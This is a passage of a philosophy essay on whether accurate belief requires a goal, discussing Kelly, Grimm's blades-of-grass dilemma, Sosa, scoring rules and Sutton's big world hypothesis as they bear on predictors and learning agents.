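Another reply is that belief by its nature aims at truth, so anyone who forms a belief takes on that aim. Kelly compares this to saying that because a heart's aim is to pump blood, everyone with a heart aims to have one that pumps blood. The inference fails for hearts, so he sees no reason to accept it for beliefs. Evidence can also give someone a reason to believe something before they have any belief about it.

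Instrumentalists can also judge how well someone's way of forming beliefs would serve the goal of believing what is true, whether or not the person has that goal. Kelly objects that this is no longer instrumental rationality, which depends on the goals people actually have. He may be right about the name, but the approach describes fairly well how engineers score a predictor, using a standard that isn't the predictor's own goal. More recently, some instrumentalists have based reasons for belief on the aims of groups. On this view, Kelly could have a reason to follow the evidence because he belongs to a community that wants the truth.

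It also isn't clear which goal the believer should have. *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010) lists several proposals, such as believing all truths and nothing else, having no false beliefs right now, and having a good balance of truth over falsehood in the long run. The balance matters because someone could get every true belief by believing everything, or avoid every false one by believing nothing.

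Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false belief costs c, and having no belief is worth 0. Believing something with probability p is then worth p − c(1 − p), which is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

A person whose c is 1 should believe anything more likely than not, while someone whose c is 9 should wait until the probability is above 90 percent. If a claim is 80 percent likely, the first person believes it and the second doesn't, but both can agree that the evidence makes it 80 percent likely. What they care about affects when they are willing to call it a belief, but not how strong the evidence is.

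### Counting blades of grass

Someone who counts the blades of grass on a lawn learns a truth that nobody needs. Such truths are awkward for the view that beliefs are good or bad according to how well they serve the goal of truth. The philosopher Stephen Grimm used them to pose a dilemma, which the Harvard handout also discusses.

Grimm finds it deeply implausible that every truth is worth having for its own sake, since that would include the number of blades of grass. But if only interesting or important truths were worth having, it would make no sense to call a belief about grass justified or unjustified, and it does make sense. In Grimm's example, a man idly scans his desk for dust, counts without paying attention and concludes that there are 18 specks. His conclusion is little more than a guess, and we can criticize it even though dust doesn't matter.

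The handout points out that a man who starts counting dust may have become interested in it, so a belief formed automatically would be a better example. If a bus passenger notices a red car and comes to believe it was blue, she has made a mistake about something that never interested her.

Ernest Sosa argues that we can judge how well something serves the values of an activity without deciding whether the activity is worthwhile, just as we can call a chess move bad without thinking that anyone ought to play chess. Grimm replies that calling a belief unjustified does more than assess skill, because it also reproaches the believer and gives him a reason to reconsider. That may be true of people, but we can say that a predictor gives the wrong probability without reproaching it, so Sosa's answer seems good enough for machines.

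Grimm's solution is that we have a duty to look after our beliefs because other people might need a truth that we don't. The handout's objection is that, by the same reasoning, nobody should crumple a piece of paper, because someone might want it smooth. A learner with limited memory has an even better reason to reject such a duty.

### Accuracy and importance

These arguments use two standards, accuracy and importance. Accuracy is how well a belief or prediction fits the facts, and importance is how much it matters to be accurate about those facts. One way to find out which standard needs a goal is to change the goal and see whether each judgment changes.

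Suppose a lawn has 41,400 blades of grass. A careful count gives 41,380 and a careless one gives 30,000. Three people judge the result:

| Person | Which count is more accurate? | Was careful counting worth an afternoon? |
|---|---|---|
| A seed seller testing a new grass | The careful one | Yes |
| A homeowner who wants the lawn mown | The careful one | No |
| Someone with no goals of any kind | The careful one | No basis for an answer |

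The goal changes how important the count is judged to be, but the judgment of its accuracy is the same in every row. Popper would add that someone had to decide what counts as a blade of grass, and that an interest may well have guided that choice. But once the question is fixed, wanting a different answer doesn't make the careless count more accurate.

Accuracy depends more on values when we combine several questions. Suppose one predictor gives the truth a probability of 0.999 on one yes-or-no question and 0.02 on another, while a second predictor gives it 0.3 on both. By log loss, the second is better, with a total of 3.5 bits against 5.6. If the penalty is instead the square of the probability given to the wrong answer, the first is slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.98. Choosing a penalty means deciding how bad it is to be confidently wrong. On either question alone, though, the predictor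 that gave the truth the higher probability does better under both penalties. Blackwell's order likewise ranks some sources of information without reference to a goal but leaves others unranked.

Sutton is therefore right that a system needs a goal before one action can be better than another, and probably right that it needs a goal to judge what is important. But his argument doesn't show that a system needs a goal to be accurate, and his remarks about world models suggest that it doesn't.

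His best case for goals may come from what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. An agent therefore has to approximate the world, and should fit its approximation to the part it encounters. To do that, it seems to need some standard of what is important, as it does when its memory is limited.

But even this doesn't strictly require a goal. A tally with room for only ten entries could keep the ten moves the robot makes most often, and its average accuracy on those moves could improve for years. If the robot hardly ever uses the fire exit, the tally will drop it. That is correct under the rule of keeping the most frequent moves, and only someone who might need to get out would have reason to call it a mistake.
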